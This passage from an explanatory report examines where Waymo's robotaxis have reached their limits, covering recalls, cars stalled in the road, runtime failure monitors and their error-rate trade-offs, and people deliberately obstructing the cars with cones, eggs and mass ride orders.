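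The cause was a feature Waymo had designed to keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated August 20, 2025, changed how the cars predict what other road users are about to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and move off to clear the path.

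In this case the road had not changed, and school buses were stopping as they always had. Waymo reported that the behavior appeared only with the August release, although the feature itself was older. The software change put a situation the cars had been handling outside their domain of competence, while the conditions in which Waymo allowed them to drive stayed the same. A test result for one version of the software therefore may not hold for the next.

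Waymo installed a correction between November 5 and November 17, 2025, and filed a recall for 3,067 vehicles in December. Early signs suggested that the correction was incomplete. Austin's school district had reported 19 incidents to NHTSA, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the district also listed at least five violations that happened after Waymo had assured it the problem was fixed. Because the rollout took 12 days, a few late violations might have involved cars that had not yet received the update.

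On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether a software update had stopped them from illegally passing school buses. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the incidents happened after November 2025, when Waymo said every affected car had the update. Either the update did not fully fix the original fault, or the cars also pass school buses for another reason.

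The second of the November 2026 recalls concerns people who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal reports that it followed a collision in which a Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily hid the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. Presumably the car treated the instruction as over once it could no longer see the officer, whereas a human driver would normally remember that the officer was still there.

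In 2014, Autor listed an officer directing traffic among the things that made the Google car call for its human operator. Waymo's cars can now follow such directions at least some of the time, so the performance limit has moved outward and this failure lies in a narrower case. Waymo finished updating the software on November 6, two weeks before it announced the recall. Hogan notes that an officer may direct a robotaxi onto a freeway, where its operator doesn't allow it to go. Better gesture recognition wouldn't solve that problem.

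### Cars that stopped in the way

In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals, and Waymo cars stopped in the streets. Barmann attributes the resulting gridlock to the cars being unable to get through intersections without working signals.

Waymo gave a different explanation. It said that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and that they had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The outage produced so many of these requests at once that some answers came late, and the cars waited in the road for them.

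If Waymo is right, most of these cars could drive through the intersection, but there were too few people to give them permission. A request for confirmation causes little delay when one signal fails. When a large part of a city loses power, many cars ask at the same time, and a team large enough for normal days falls behind. Waymo's figure includes successes but not failures, so it doesn't show that the cars could have managed every intersection alone. It does make it unlikely that they were generally unable to handle dark signals.

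The following summer, the cars blocked traffic again. Dozens of Waymo vehicles stalled in gridlock after the fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge on July 4, 2026, and crews had to tow several that had run out of charge, according to *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026). San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, complained in a letter to California's transportation secretary that the cars had struggled with the growing numbers of vehicles and pedestrians and then "became immobilized in travel lanes, blocking key streets" (quoted in Barmann).

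It is uncertain how much of the jam the robotaxis caused. Barmann says traffic was already congested before the cars made it worse, and one of the companies blaming Waymo was Uber, which has its own interest in the city's ride business. Human drivers were stuck too, and one resident reported two hours in traffic. But a person at the wheel can turn around, squeeze past an obstacle or ask a police officer what to do, while an empty car stopped in a lane needs someone to reach it by radio link or tow truck.

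Waymo replied, in a statement to the *San Francisco Chronicle*, that it had supported some of the city's biggest events, including World Cup games and that year's Super Bowl, and would continue to work with city agencies. This is some evidence that the cars can sometimes cope with crowds, but it doesn't explain what went wrong on July 4. Mayor Lurie wanted Waymo to show in advance that it could keep people moving and respond to breakdowns as they happened, an approach he called "prove it before you deploy it". He doesn't seem to have asked for a ban on robotaxis at major events.

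Popa reports that at least two cars failed in the other way during the same holiday, driving over fireworks that people had lit in the road, and that one of the cars caught fire.

California had already adopted new regulations for driverless vehicles in April 2026, as California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announces. They allow emergency officials to send an operator an electronic geofence, and the operator must then direct its cars to leave or avoid the area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. This should work well for cars that haven't arrived yet. But a car that has a flat battery or is boxed in by stationary traffic can't leave, so on a night like July 4 officials would have to send the order before the streets filled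 up.

### Why a fix for one failure can cause the other

The two kinds of failure are connected, because making a car less likely to block traffic also makes it more likely to move. The school-bus fault came from a feature meant to prevent obstruction. Cruise's car dragged a pedestrian in 2023 because it was pulling over to clear the lane. In San Antonio, the car kept going on a road where stopping would also have been dangerous.

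A simple model makes the trade-off clearer. Suppose a car estimates a probability *p* that the way ahead is unsafe. Let *H* be the harm of driving on when it is unsafe, and *B* the harm of blocking the road when it is safe. Stopping is the better choice when the expected harm of driving on is greater:

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*, which is the same as *p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*)

If driving into a flood is 20 times as bad as a needless stop on a quiet street, the car should stop whenever the chance of impassable water is above 1/21, or about 5%. A needless stop on a fast road might be ten times as bad as on the quiet street, which would raise the threshold to 10/30, or about 33%. A car that estimates a 20% chance of impassable water would therefore stop on the quiet street and continue on the fast one.

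The numbers are invented, and Waymo hasn't described its software in these terms. But the model produces the same pattern as the flood recall, in which the defect appeared only on faster roads. Adjusting the threshold is an unsatisfactory remedy in the model, because a threshold low enough to keep more cars out of floods and work zones also leaves more cars stopped in the road for no reason. Reducing both problems requires a better estimate of *p*, which is what Waymo was attempting in June when it improved the recognition of construction zones.

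A car can also get a better estimate by asking remote staff, but it has to do something while it waits for the answer. During the power cut, the cars waited where they were.

### Which limits had the cars reached?

Waymo's accounts indicate that some of the cars that drove on had failed to detect any change, but the accounts don't support that explanation for the rest.

| Case | Had the car detected the relevant thing? | What Waymo changed first |
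|---|---|---|
| Phoenix ramp closures, April 2026 | No, it missed the signs | Restricted freeway driving |
| Bay Area lane closures, May 2026 | Unclear | Restricted freeway driving |
| San Antonio flood, April 2026 | Yes | Excluded times and places with a flood risk |
| School buses, from September 2025 | Yes, it slowed or stopped for the bus | Software |
| Officer directing traffic, 2026 | Yes, until something hid the officer | Software |

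In the last three cases, the cars recognized the unusual situations but made poor decisions about how to respond.

None of these cars was outside its permitted streets, hours or weather. The freeways were open to Waymo's driverless service when the cars entered the work zones, and Waymo added the flood exclusions only after the San Antonio incident. In the notation of the previous section, the conditions were inside the declared domain *D* but outside the domain of competence *C*, a gap that Waymo discovered through these incidents.

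The stopped cars are weaker evidence about performance. A car that waits for confirmation at a dark signal has reached a limit set by its operator, and it may be able to cross safely without that confirmation. The July 4 cars are harder to classify, because nobody can drive through a solid crowd and Waymo's statement gave no cause. The distinction matters little to the city, since a blocked street delays a fire engine whether or not the car could have moved.

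After a failure, an operator can usually narrow the permission limit much faster than it can improve performance. Waymo excluded flood-prone roads on the same day, but its school-bus update reached the last car eight weeks after the first known incident, and its June work-zone update came six weeks after the Bay Area entries. But a limit imposed this quickly is crude. To keep its cars out of a few closed lanes, Waymo stopped driverless trips on every freeway it served, including stretches with no roadworks.

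Where driverless cars operate is a poor guide to what they can do. Waymo's freeway service stopped in May 2026, began to return in June and stopped again in November. The freeways changed little over that time and the software probably improved, but Waymo's and the DMV's confidence in the software changed.

Narrowing the domain also works only if the service can do without the excluded part. A robotaxi can usually reach its destination on surface streets if freeways are off limits. School buses and officers directing traffic appear on those streets, so Waymo could have avoided them only by giving up much of its service. It relied on new software instead, and a year later the regulator was asking whether the school-bus correction had worked.

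## Can a machine tell that it has left its limits?

A machine can sometimes tell that it has left its limits. Some runtime monitors, which check conditions while the machine is working, catch a fair share of its failures. In published tests, though, they also miss many and raise false alarms far more often than a robotaxi service could tolerate.

Operators need monitors because planning can't always keep a vehicle inside its domain. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) treats some exits from the domain as inevitable on open roads, using automated trucks that drive between depots as its example.

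### What a monitor can check

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) sort monitors by whether they examine the operating conditions, the incoming sensor data or the behavior of the model that interprets the data.

A monitor of operating conditions applies rules to the attributes in the domain. In Port Ellery, it would compare the car's street, the speed limit there and the reported rainfall with the stated limits. Engineers can read such rules and verify them one at a time. Getting the values is harder. A map supplies the speed limit, but the monitor also needs some way to detect standing water or a faded lane line.

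In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026), Ünal, Dierend and colleagues tested whether general-purpose AI models that take images and text could do this without special training. They collected 2,320 photographs of 232 things a domain might mention, such as road markings, signs and kinds of weather. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, correctly identified what was shown in 73% of the photographs. The team, which includes Volkswagen employees, judged this too low for use on board, because a car that overlooks a condition may drive where it shouldn't. Newer models may do better, but the test was easier than driving, since each photograph showed its subject clearly and most were taken in daylight.

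A monitor of sensor data scores how unfamiliar the input looks, but it may not identify what is wrong. Dario and colleagues measured the brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and number of edges in each camera image. They calculated the usual range of each property from the training images, and their monitor rejected any image with an extreme value.

Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, use a more elaborate score for robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Their monitor reads the numbers in the model's last layer and computes how far they are from those for the training data. The measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which in its general form is:

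*d*(*x*) = √((*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*))

Here *x* is the list of numbers for the current input, *μ* is the average over the training data, and Σ describes how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. A large change adds much more to the distance if it is in something that was nearly constant in training than if it is in something that varied a lot.

Other monitors look for signs that the model itself is failing, such as disagreement between several copies of it. Engineers can train the copies from different random starting points and give them all the same input. Their outputs tend to match in familiar situations and may differ in unfamiliar ones. But because the copies learned from the same data, they can all make the same mistake, and then their agreement is misleading.

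Slow progress is another sign that a robot has left its limits. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, fitted a linear formula that estimates, from a robot model's internal values, how much of the task remains. Halfway through the usual time for a task, about 50% should remain. If the formula gives 90%, the robot is 40 percentage points behind, and the monitor's score is 0.4.

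An example in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* helps explain why one kind of check is rarely enough. If a company develops a car for the European market, a Chinese traffic sign is outside its domain. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but few training images may include it. The car may also misread a sign that appeared in training, because the model failed to learn it. A rule that keeps the car in Europe deals only with the Chinese sign. An unfamiliarity score may flag the rare sign, but it probably won't flag the badly learned sign, because that sign looks like the training data.

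### The score and the threshold

Most monitors reduce what they find to a score *s*, which is higher when the situation looks stranger or more dangerous, and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold *δ*. A missed detection is a case outside the machine's limits that doesn't trigger an alarm. A false alarm is an alarm in a case the machine could have handled. The two error rates are:

miss rate = P(*s* ≤ *δ* | outside the limits)

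false-alarm rate = P(*s* > *δ* | inside the limits)

Raising *δ* can lower the false-alarm rate but never the miss rate, and lowering *δ* does the reverse. In practice, no value of *δ* eliminates both kinds of error, because some cases inside the limits score higher than some cases outside them. For example, a harmless pattern of shadows in a camera image may score higher than a thin film of ice.

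Even a monitor with low error rates can produce many false alarms when real cases are rare. Suppose that one in 10,000 of Waymo's roughly 500,000 weekly rides, or about 50, meets a condition outside the domain. A monitor that catches 95% of them misses two or three. If it also raises a false alarm on 1% of the other rides, it causes about 5,000 needless stops or calls for help, and fewer than 1% of its alarms are real.

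To see the effect of moving the threshold, assume also that the scores inside and outside the limits follow bell curves of equal width. Placing the averages about four standard deviations apart reproduces the rates above, and other thresholds then give these results:

| False-alarm rate | Needless alarms a week | Share of real cases caught | Real cases missed, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25,000 | 99% | 0.5 |
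| 1% | 5,000 | 95% | 2.5 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 81% | 9.5 |
| 0.01% | 50 | 60% | 20 |

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how the car responds to them. If each one prompts a call to a remote team, five thousand a week is about 30 calls an hour for the whole fleet. The team could probably answer these unless they all came at once, as they did in the San Francisco power cut. It would be much worse if the cars stopped in traffic lanes each time.

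Under the invented figures in the flood example, a car on a quiet street should stop only if the chance of danger is above about 5%. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the chance of danger after an alarm is just under 1%, which is enough to justify a call but not a stop. At a 0.1% rate, it is about 7.5%, which is enough to justify a stop. A car could therefore call at a low threshold and stop at a higher one. *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems* (2021) proposes something similar for cars with a human driver. The system forecasts conditions some way ahead and gives a standard warning at one probability of leaving the domain and a critical warning at a higher one.

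### Tests on driving and landing data

The example counts false alarms per ride, but a monitor checks the road continually and can be wrong at any moment. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, therefore counted false alarms per minute. They ran four planners, which are neural networks that turn sensor data into a path for the car, on recordings of real driving, so no car drove the planned paths. Their best monitor is a small network that uses a planner's internal values and its predictions about nearby road users. It estimates whether the planned path will come within a meter of someone in the next three seconds, which they counted as a collision.

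The team trained the monitor on 700 scenes and tested it on 150 others, about 50 minutes of driving. When they set the threshold to allow one false alarm every two minutes, the monitor caught 34% to 54% of the collision episodes, depending on the planner. With a false alarm every 30 seconds, it caught 71% to 84%.

These rates are far from those in the worked example. If a ride lasts 15 minutes, a false alarm on 1% of rides means one every 25 hours, and even the stricter setting in this test produced 750 times as many. The comparison is unfair to commercial robotaxis, because the research planners performed poorly, with plans that led into a new collision episode every 26 to 45 seconds. Xiong and colleagues also note that 50 minutes of driving is too little to measure a rate as low as one false alarm an hour. So the test gives no evidence that a monitor can be good enough for a taxi service,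 but it doesn't rule that out.

They also tested disagreement between copies of a planner, by retraining two of the planners five times each and having each planner's five copies vote on whether the path was clear. For one planner, the vote separated safe plans from dangerous ones no better than the same check on a single copy.

Dario and colleagues tested how well the different kinds of monitor work together, on a system that finds the runway in computer-generated images of an aircraft's approach. The system made errors on about 20% of 2,212 test images. Together, the three kinds of monitor caught about half of these errors but also needlessly rejected 31% of all the images.

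The monitors caught 48% of the errors, but they rejected 41% of all the images, so rejecting the same number at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. The check on operating conditions rejected 23% of the images the system got wrong and 20% of those it got right. Its rules set limits on the aircraft's position and angle, and crossing those limits had little to do with whether the system failed. The check on the model's internal values did better, rejecting 20% of the errors and only 8% of the correct results.

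Unfamiliar input isn't always dangerous either. When the researchers added a small amount of noise to the images, the unfamiliarity monitor rejected nearly all of them, although the system still got 68% right. They chose simple monitors to illustrate each kind, so better ones might do much more. In *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), a simple rule based on how many seconds the car is behind the vehicle ahead did about as badly, flagging 4 of 9 unsafe cases and 33 of 91 safe ones.

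### Not noticing

A monitor may fail to detect the change, as when Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* distinguishes two ways this can happen: a truck may misread a condition, or it may read the condition correctly but fail to classify it as outside the domain. The paper suggests that operators track how often their trucks fail to detect snowfall.

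Monitors are prone to missing the same things as the systems they check, because they often rely on the same perception. In tests by Xiong and colleagues, between 11% and 21% of collisions involved an object the planner had not detected. A simpler version of their monitor caught some of these collisions, but fewer of these than of the collisions with detected objects.

A separate model could help a machine tell when it has left its limits. *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (Runwal, Gajare and colleagues, 2026) proposes running a vision-language model alongside the driving software to look for hazards that depend on context. Such models are large, so engineers compress them so they run fast enough in a car. One compression method worked, but with another the model caught only 10.6% of the hazards.

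### Noticing and choosing the wrong response

A machine can also detect a problem and respond badly, as the Waymo car in San Antonio did when it drove slowly into flood water.

Making the car more cautious after an alarm also has drawbacks. *Centaur* (2025) tested several measures of a driving planner's uncertainty, and the best one flagged 62.8% of the planner's failures. Switching the car to a cautious fallback path after an alarm lowered its overall driving score, and the drop was larger for measures that identified more failures.

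How much stopping helps also depends on the hazard. Xiong and colleagues connected their monitor to the brakes in a simulator and ran one of the planners through scenes designed to cause crashes. The planner crashed in 63.9% of runs without the monitor and 23.7% with automatic braking. Braking cut the crash rate from 36.6% to 0.6% for stationary objects, but only from 85.2% to 55.6% when another road user approached head-on, probably in part because a stopped car can still be hit. Every scene was dangerous, so the test couldn't measure the harm from braking for no reason.

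*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) compared responses more directly. The researchers saved the state of a simulated robot arm at many points during each attempt at a task, then replayed the attempt from those points with different responses. For one robot model, 14 of 66 failed attempts included a point from which the robot would probably have succeeded by carrying on. A scripted recovery, in which the arm paused, put down what it was holding, pulled back and tried again, raised this to 33. But with a deliberately weakened robot, the same script lowered the number of recoverable failures from 51 to 41 out of 87.

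They also considered the simplest response, which is to stop and start again. A false alarm then throws away an attempt that would have succeeded. If *p* is the share of attempts that fail, the highest false-alarm rate worth accepting is:

*f*\* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (saving per failure) / (cost per false alarm)

In one set of tests, 13.7% of attempts failed, or about 0.159 failures per success. An immediate alarm saved the equivalent of about 0.23 resets per failure, while a late false alarm added about 1.30, because the robot had to reset and do the task again. Even if a detector caught every failure, false alarms on about 2.8% of successful attempts (0.159 × 0.23 / 1.30) would cancel out the savings. Across the main tests, this limit ranged from 2.0% to 3.3%.

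The real monitors did worse than that. The researchers set the thresholds for a 5% false-alarm rate, but on new attempts one monitor's rate was about 7% and another's was 26.5%. In the main tests, none of them clearly beat doing nothing. One did better on a weakened robot that failed 34% of the time, which fits the arithmetic, since a monitor can help more when failures are common. However, all the failures were time-outs. Many more false alarms would be worth accepting if a failure meant a broken glass or an injured person.

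### Noticing too late

A monitor can correctly detect a failure too late to help. Bhardwaj and colleagues compared monitors on 600 simulated attempts at robot tasks, half of which failed. With false alarms held to about 5%, the best monitor had detected 37% of the failures by the middle of an attempt. The highest detection rate by the end was 77%, but by then the robot may already have dropped the object it was holding.

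Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues measured when robots had their last chance to recover. For the robot model with 66 failures, that chance typically came around step 64 of 220 if the scripted recovery was available. A monitor that watched for lack of movement raised its alarm at step 133 on average.

Some failures also give little warning. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested their progress monitor on a real robot arm. It worked well for stacking blocks, but when the robot poured coffee beans, the monitor scored failed moments higher than successful ones only 26% of the time, which is worse than guessing. They suggest that a few spilled beans take up too little of the image to change the model's internal values much. The result is uncertain because the robot made only 20 attempts at each task. A version of the monitor trained on other tasks scored 84% on coffee pouring.

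For a car, being too late is a matter of distance. If a check takes *t* seconds, the car is traveling at speed *v* and it brakes at a steady rate *a*, the distance it needs is:

*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

Runwal and colleagues propose a vision-language monitor that takes about half a second per check. At 65 mph, a car covers about 48 feet in that time. Firm braking at 6 meters per second squared takes another 230 feet, so the check has to begin when the hazard is at least 280 feet away. If a wet road halves the deceleration, that distance rises to about 510 feet, and the rain may also shorten the sensors' range.

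Reducing false alarms can add to the delay. *LSRE* (2025) describes a monitor that raised false alarms in 8.29% of frames during 30 minutes of normal driving in a simulator. A filter that smoothed the warnings over time cut this to 0.98%. But a filter that ignores brief warnings must usually wait to see whether a warning lasts, and a car at 65 mph travels another 48 feet in each extra half second.

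A monitor can gain time by predicting further ahead, but distant predictions are less certain. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), monitors that looked only one or two steps ahead reacted too late. The share of false rejections rose from 1% at one step to 11% at six, but fell to 2% at eight. Looking ahead also helps only with hazards that give some warning. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a truck 40 feet in front of a car doing 40 mph, no alarm can come early enough for the car to stop.

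## How easily can people stop a robotaxi on purpose?

One person can stop a robotaxi by standing in front of it, and people have also used traffic cones. Stopping a whole robotaxi service is much harder. Deliberate obstruction seems to have held up only a tiny share of rides so far, though it has left some passengers in danger.

A person can stop a robotaxi by standing at its bumper even if the car drives perfectly, because staying still is the right choice once it has detected them. In the model used for the flood, the chance *p* that the way ahead is unsafe is close to 1, and the harm *H* of driving on may be a death. No ordinary disruption from blocking the road could justify moving, so the car waits for as long as the person stays.

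A human taxi driver can argue with someone blocking the car, get out and move a cone, or look for another way out. An empty robotaxi has nobody to do these things, and a passenger in the back has no controls.

A cone stops a robotaxi only because the software treats it as marking a place where the car must not go. The car could easily drive over it, so the cone isn't a physical limit.

### A game of chicken at the crosswalk

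Adam Millard-Ball described a milder version of the problem in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), which first appeared online in 2016. He used game theory to analyze how pedestrians would treat self-driving cars, mainly at crosswalks.

In a game of chicken, two drivers speed toward each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but if neither does, they crash. A pedestrian and a driver who reach a crosswalk at the same time are in a similar position. The invented payoffs below show how the game works, with the pedestrian's listed first.

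| | Driver yields | Driver keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian crosses** | 1, 0 | −100, −10 |
| **Pedestrian waits** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

Suppose a driver and a pedestrian meet in a game where going first is worth 1 to either of them and waiting is worth 0. A collision is bad for the driver and far worse for the pedestrian. The game has two stable outcomes, in which one side goes and the other gives way, and which one occurs depends on what each expects the other to do. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes residents of Rome walking calmly into traffic where tourists hesitate, because the residents know how local drivers behave.

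Let *q* be the chance that the driver keeps going. Crossing is then worth (1 − *q*) − 100*q* on average, and waiting is worth 0, so the pedestrian should cross only if:

*q* < 1/101, or about 1%

Human drivers are unpredictable enough to keep *q* above that level at many crossings. Pedestrians know that human drivers may run them over, and they act accordingly (The Register, 2016). A car that always yields lowers *q* to almost zero, so the pedestrian can cross every time.

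Millard-Ball therefore predicted that pedestrians would be able to act "with impunity". According to UC Santa Cruz, he thought this might help cities shift toward neighborhoods designed for walking, but could also discourage people from adopting the cars because they would move slowly through traffic. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), he imagined Manhattan, San Francisco and downtown Phoenix gridlocked in 2050.

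The prediction depends on pedestrians knowing which cars are driverless, as The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars Into Traffic Jam Hell* points out. Suppose human drivers keep going 5% of the time, driverless cars never do, and pedestrians can't tell them apart. If a share *a* of the cars are driverless, the chance that a car keeps going is *q* = 0.05(1 − *a*), which is below 1/101 only when *a* is above about 80%. But today's robotaxis carry conspicuous sensors, so a pedestrian who recognizes one can expect it to stop even when most other cars have human drivers.

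Gridlock of this kind hasn't become common in the cities Waymo serves, but robotaxis are still a small part of the traffic there, so its absence doesn't test Millard-Ball's prediction. The incidents of deliberate obstruction don't test it either, because the prediction is about pedestrians who hold up a car only while they cross the street, not protesters or vandals who want to keep it there.

### Cones, fires and eggs

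In the summer of 2023, an activist group called Safe Street Rebel used traffic cones to immobilize driverless cars in San Francisco. Fortune (2023) reported that the "Week of Cone" took place in July, while state regulators were deciding whether to let Waymo and Cruise operate around the clock. *Anonymous protesters immobilize driverless cars using traffic cones* (Kerr, 2023) reports that the group's members went out after dark on e-bikes and wore masks because it was unclear whether disabling the cars was legal. When KQED asked the companies why a cone could disable their cars, neither responded.

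The fleets were small then, with Waymo running about 100 cars in the city at a time and Cruise running 100 by day and 300 at night. The protests drew attention, but in August the regulators approved the expansion by three votes to one. In Northern California Public Media's *Armed with traffic cones, protesters are immobilizing driverless cars*, an organizer says, "We don't really need traffic cones to show how vulnerable they are." The companies replied that their cars were far safer than human drivers. Cruise lost its driverless permits that October because of a crash and its dealings with officials afterward, not because of the protests.

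Other people set out to destroy the cars. In February 2024, a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown surrounded an empty Waymo, smashed its windows and threw a lit firework inside, according to Hoodline (2026). In June 2025, people set Waymo cars on fire during protests in Los Angeles. An empty parked car would have been just as exposed, but a taxi driver who saw a hostile crowd gathering would probably have tried to leave.

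The most persistent campaign on record against robotaxis began after Waymo launched its Denver service in September 2026. By late November, Waymo had counted at least 30 egg attacks on its cars there. A news report quoted in Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026) describes a man stopping his car in front of the robotaxis, putting cones around them and throwing eggs, sometimes from inside his car. A Waymo investigator reported seven of the attacks to the police, who believed the same man was behind all seven. Stumpf, in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*, attributes all 30 to him.

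The man's Toyota belonged to a company that leases cars to Lyft drivers. Tangermann (2026) speculates in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* that the man may resent the competition. The police hadn't identified him, so his motive is unknown.

### When a passenger is inside

Eggs on an empty car are mostly a cleaning problem. The same kind of stop is much more serious with someone inside.

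Late one night in May 2026, two people attacked a Waymo in San Francisco's Marina district while Sherman Watson was in the front passenger seat. Barmann reports that they shattered the windshield and that Watson feared for his life. For about ten minutes, Watson couldn't sound the horn or get customer service to move the car.

In January 2026, a man pounded on the windows of a Waymo carrying Doug Fulop and two other passengers, and shouted that he wanted to kill them for "giving money to a robot". Fulop thought the man would have broken through if he had kept hitting the same window, according to The Autopian's *Waymo Incident That Trapped Harassed Passengers In Car Is A Reminder*. In 2024, two men stood in front of a Waymo and asked the woman inside for her phone number. She told KQED that this lasted a few minutes, while the car's screen displayed a message that help would come shortly.

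Another couple were in a Waymo when someone tried to cover its sensors. In ABC7 News' *SF couple describes feeling 'trapped' riding in Waymo driverless car*, Scott Moura, who directs a transportation research program at UC Berkeley, compares this to blindfolding a driver. Support staff spoke to the couple through the car, and after a few minutes the person walked away.

Waymo later told the couple that it advises riders to stay inside when a pedestrian attacks the vehicle. This is often sensible, since the doors and windows give some protection. Gazetteer SF's *Viral incident shows passenger stuck in Waymo* reports a bystander's account of women who got out of a stopped Waymo while men were jumping on it, then found themselves locked out. The advice is less reassuring if the attackers are breaking the glass.

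### Fifty cars on a dead-end street

People can also tie up robotaxis by ordering them. In July 2025, Riley Walz, a San Francisco programmer known for pranks, gathered 50 people on what he called the city's longest dead-end street. They all ordered a Waymo at once, and nobody got in. Walz called it the first "Waymo DDoS", after distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which many computers flood a server with requests so that it can't serve its real users.

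SFist's *50 Waymos Sent to Dead End SF Street In Prankster's DDoS Attack* (2025) reports that Walz published his account that October. The cars left after about ten minutes, and Waymo charged each person a $5 no-show fee. Hong (2026), in *A San Francisco ‘tech prankster’ got 50 Waymos ordered*, retold the story in August 2026 and wrote that the company had disabled rides until the next morning. The shutdown applied only within two blocks, according to Walz's fuller account in KFI AM 640's *Tech Prankster Sends 50 Waymo Cars to San Francisco Dead End* (2025).

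Better protection against hacking wouldn't have stopped the prank, because the participants used the app as any customer would. Hong nevertheless presents it as a warning about cybersecurity. In the article, Louay Abdelkader, of the automotive software company QNX, argues that lawmakers should treat protection against hacking as they came to treat airbags. There are good reasons to secure a connected car, but they have little to do with this case.

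The prank exploited a weakness in dispatching. Each order was reasonable by itself, but together they sent too many cars to a street with one way out. Similar jams can happen without a prank. By August 2023, dozens of driverless cars had already gathered in a San Francisco cul-de-sac and blocked it, apparently by mistake, according to Northern California Public Media.

### How much of the service does this affect?

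Attacks on robotaxis disrupt very few rides. The thirty in Denver between September and late November come to about three a week, while Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week across all its cities. The share of rides affected in Denver must be higher, but it would be significant only if Denver were a very small market. If the city accounted for only 1% of Waymo's rides, or about 5,000 a week, three attacks would affect 0.06% of them.

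These figures cover one city and one campaign. There appears to be no public count of deliberate obstructions across the whole service, and many short ones probably go unreported.

The cleaning costs in Denver were also low, far below the cost of a burned car. Tangermann puts the total at roughly $2,000, which is about $67 for each of the 30 attacks, or nearly $290 each if it covers only the seven that Waymo reported to the police. Waymo also lost fares while the cars were out of service for cleaning.

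The prank affected more cars at once, but briefly. If all 50 cars came and waited ten minutes, Waymo lost a little over eight hours of driving in total, plus the rides it refused nearby that night. About 32 times as many cars stopped by accident during the San Francisco power cut in December 2025. Hoodline, citing Waymo's submission to state regulators, reports that 1,593 of the company's vehicles stalled for at least two minutes.

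So at its present level, obstruction doesn't limit where Waymo can run a service. It could in a neighborhood where many people took part or where attacks were frequent enough to frighten riders away. The average incident is a poor guide to that second risk, because someone deciding whether to take a robotaxi home at night may think more about Watson's ten minutes than about the hundreds of thousands of uneventful rides.

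### What companies and prosecutors have done

Waymo's clearest success was against the prank, when it stopped taking orders in those two blocks that night. This narrowed its permission limit, as it had done after the floods and the freeway incidents, but it also left other people there without rides. A cap on the number of cars heading for one short street would be more targeted. The $5 fee was probably too small to discourage anyone, since it came to $250 for the whole group.

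Remote staff can do less when someone is physically keeping a car from moving. They can talk to the passenger and call the police, but they can't remove the attacker or safely tell the car to go while somebody is in front of it.

That leaves much of the deterrence to the law, which has been uncertain. Denver prosecutors declined to file criminal charges over the eggs because, their spokesman said, the cars weren't damaged and so no crime had taken place. Waymo disagrees, according to Stumpf, and counts the cleaning and the time out of service as damage. Prosecutors are still collecting evidence of possible damage and plan to work with the City Attorney's Office on a legal way to make the man stop.

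Their reasoning covers the eggs but not the obstruction. If a man boxes in a robotaxi for ten minutes without touching it, the car needs no repair, but a passenger may be unable to leave and the traffic behind may have to wait. Neither harm counts under a test based on damage to the car.

San Francisco has been tougher in at least one case, in which a man faced a felony vandalism charge in 2025 after four incidents involving Waymo cars. But police classed the attack on Watson's car only as "malicious mischief". Watson asked for the car's video, and Waymo refused, saying he had no proper legal justification. By Barmann's account, the police couldn't seek a warrant for the video unless Waymo, as the owner of the damaged car, wanted to press charges, so Watson had little say even though he was the one in danger.

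Cameras deter people less than one might expect. Waymo's cars carry many of them, and the Denver police had photographs and video of the man as well as the registration of his car, but they still had not identified him in late November.

### Would a car that pushes past be safer?

A passenger under attack may well want a car that can get away, and Watson tried to get customer service to move his car. Another argument for such a car comes from the game of chicken. People can block a robotaxi because they are sure it won't hit them, so a car that sometimes kept going would be harder to block.

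With the payoffs in the table, a 2% chance of being hit would be enough to deter a pedestrian who knew about it, because crossing would be worth 0.98 − 2, or about −1. But the threat works only on people who know about it and act on it. A small child who runs into the road does neither, and the car would hit 2% of these children too. A company would also have to program this behavior deliberately. The Maclean's article *The war between autonomous cars and pedestrians* predicts enormous legal problems for the industry if evidence shows that a car detected a pedestrian and hit them anyway.

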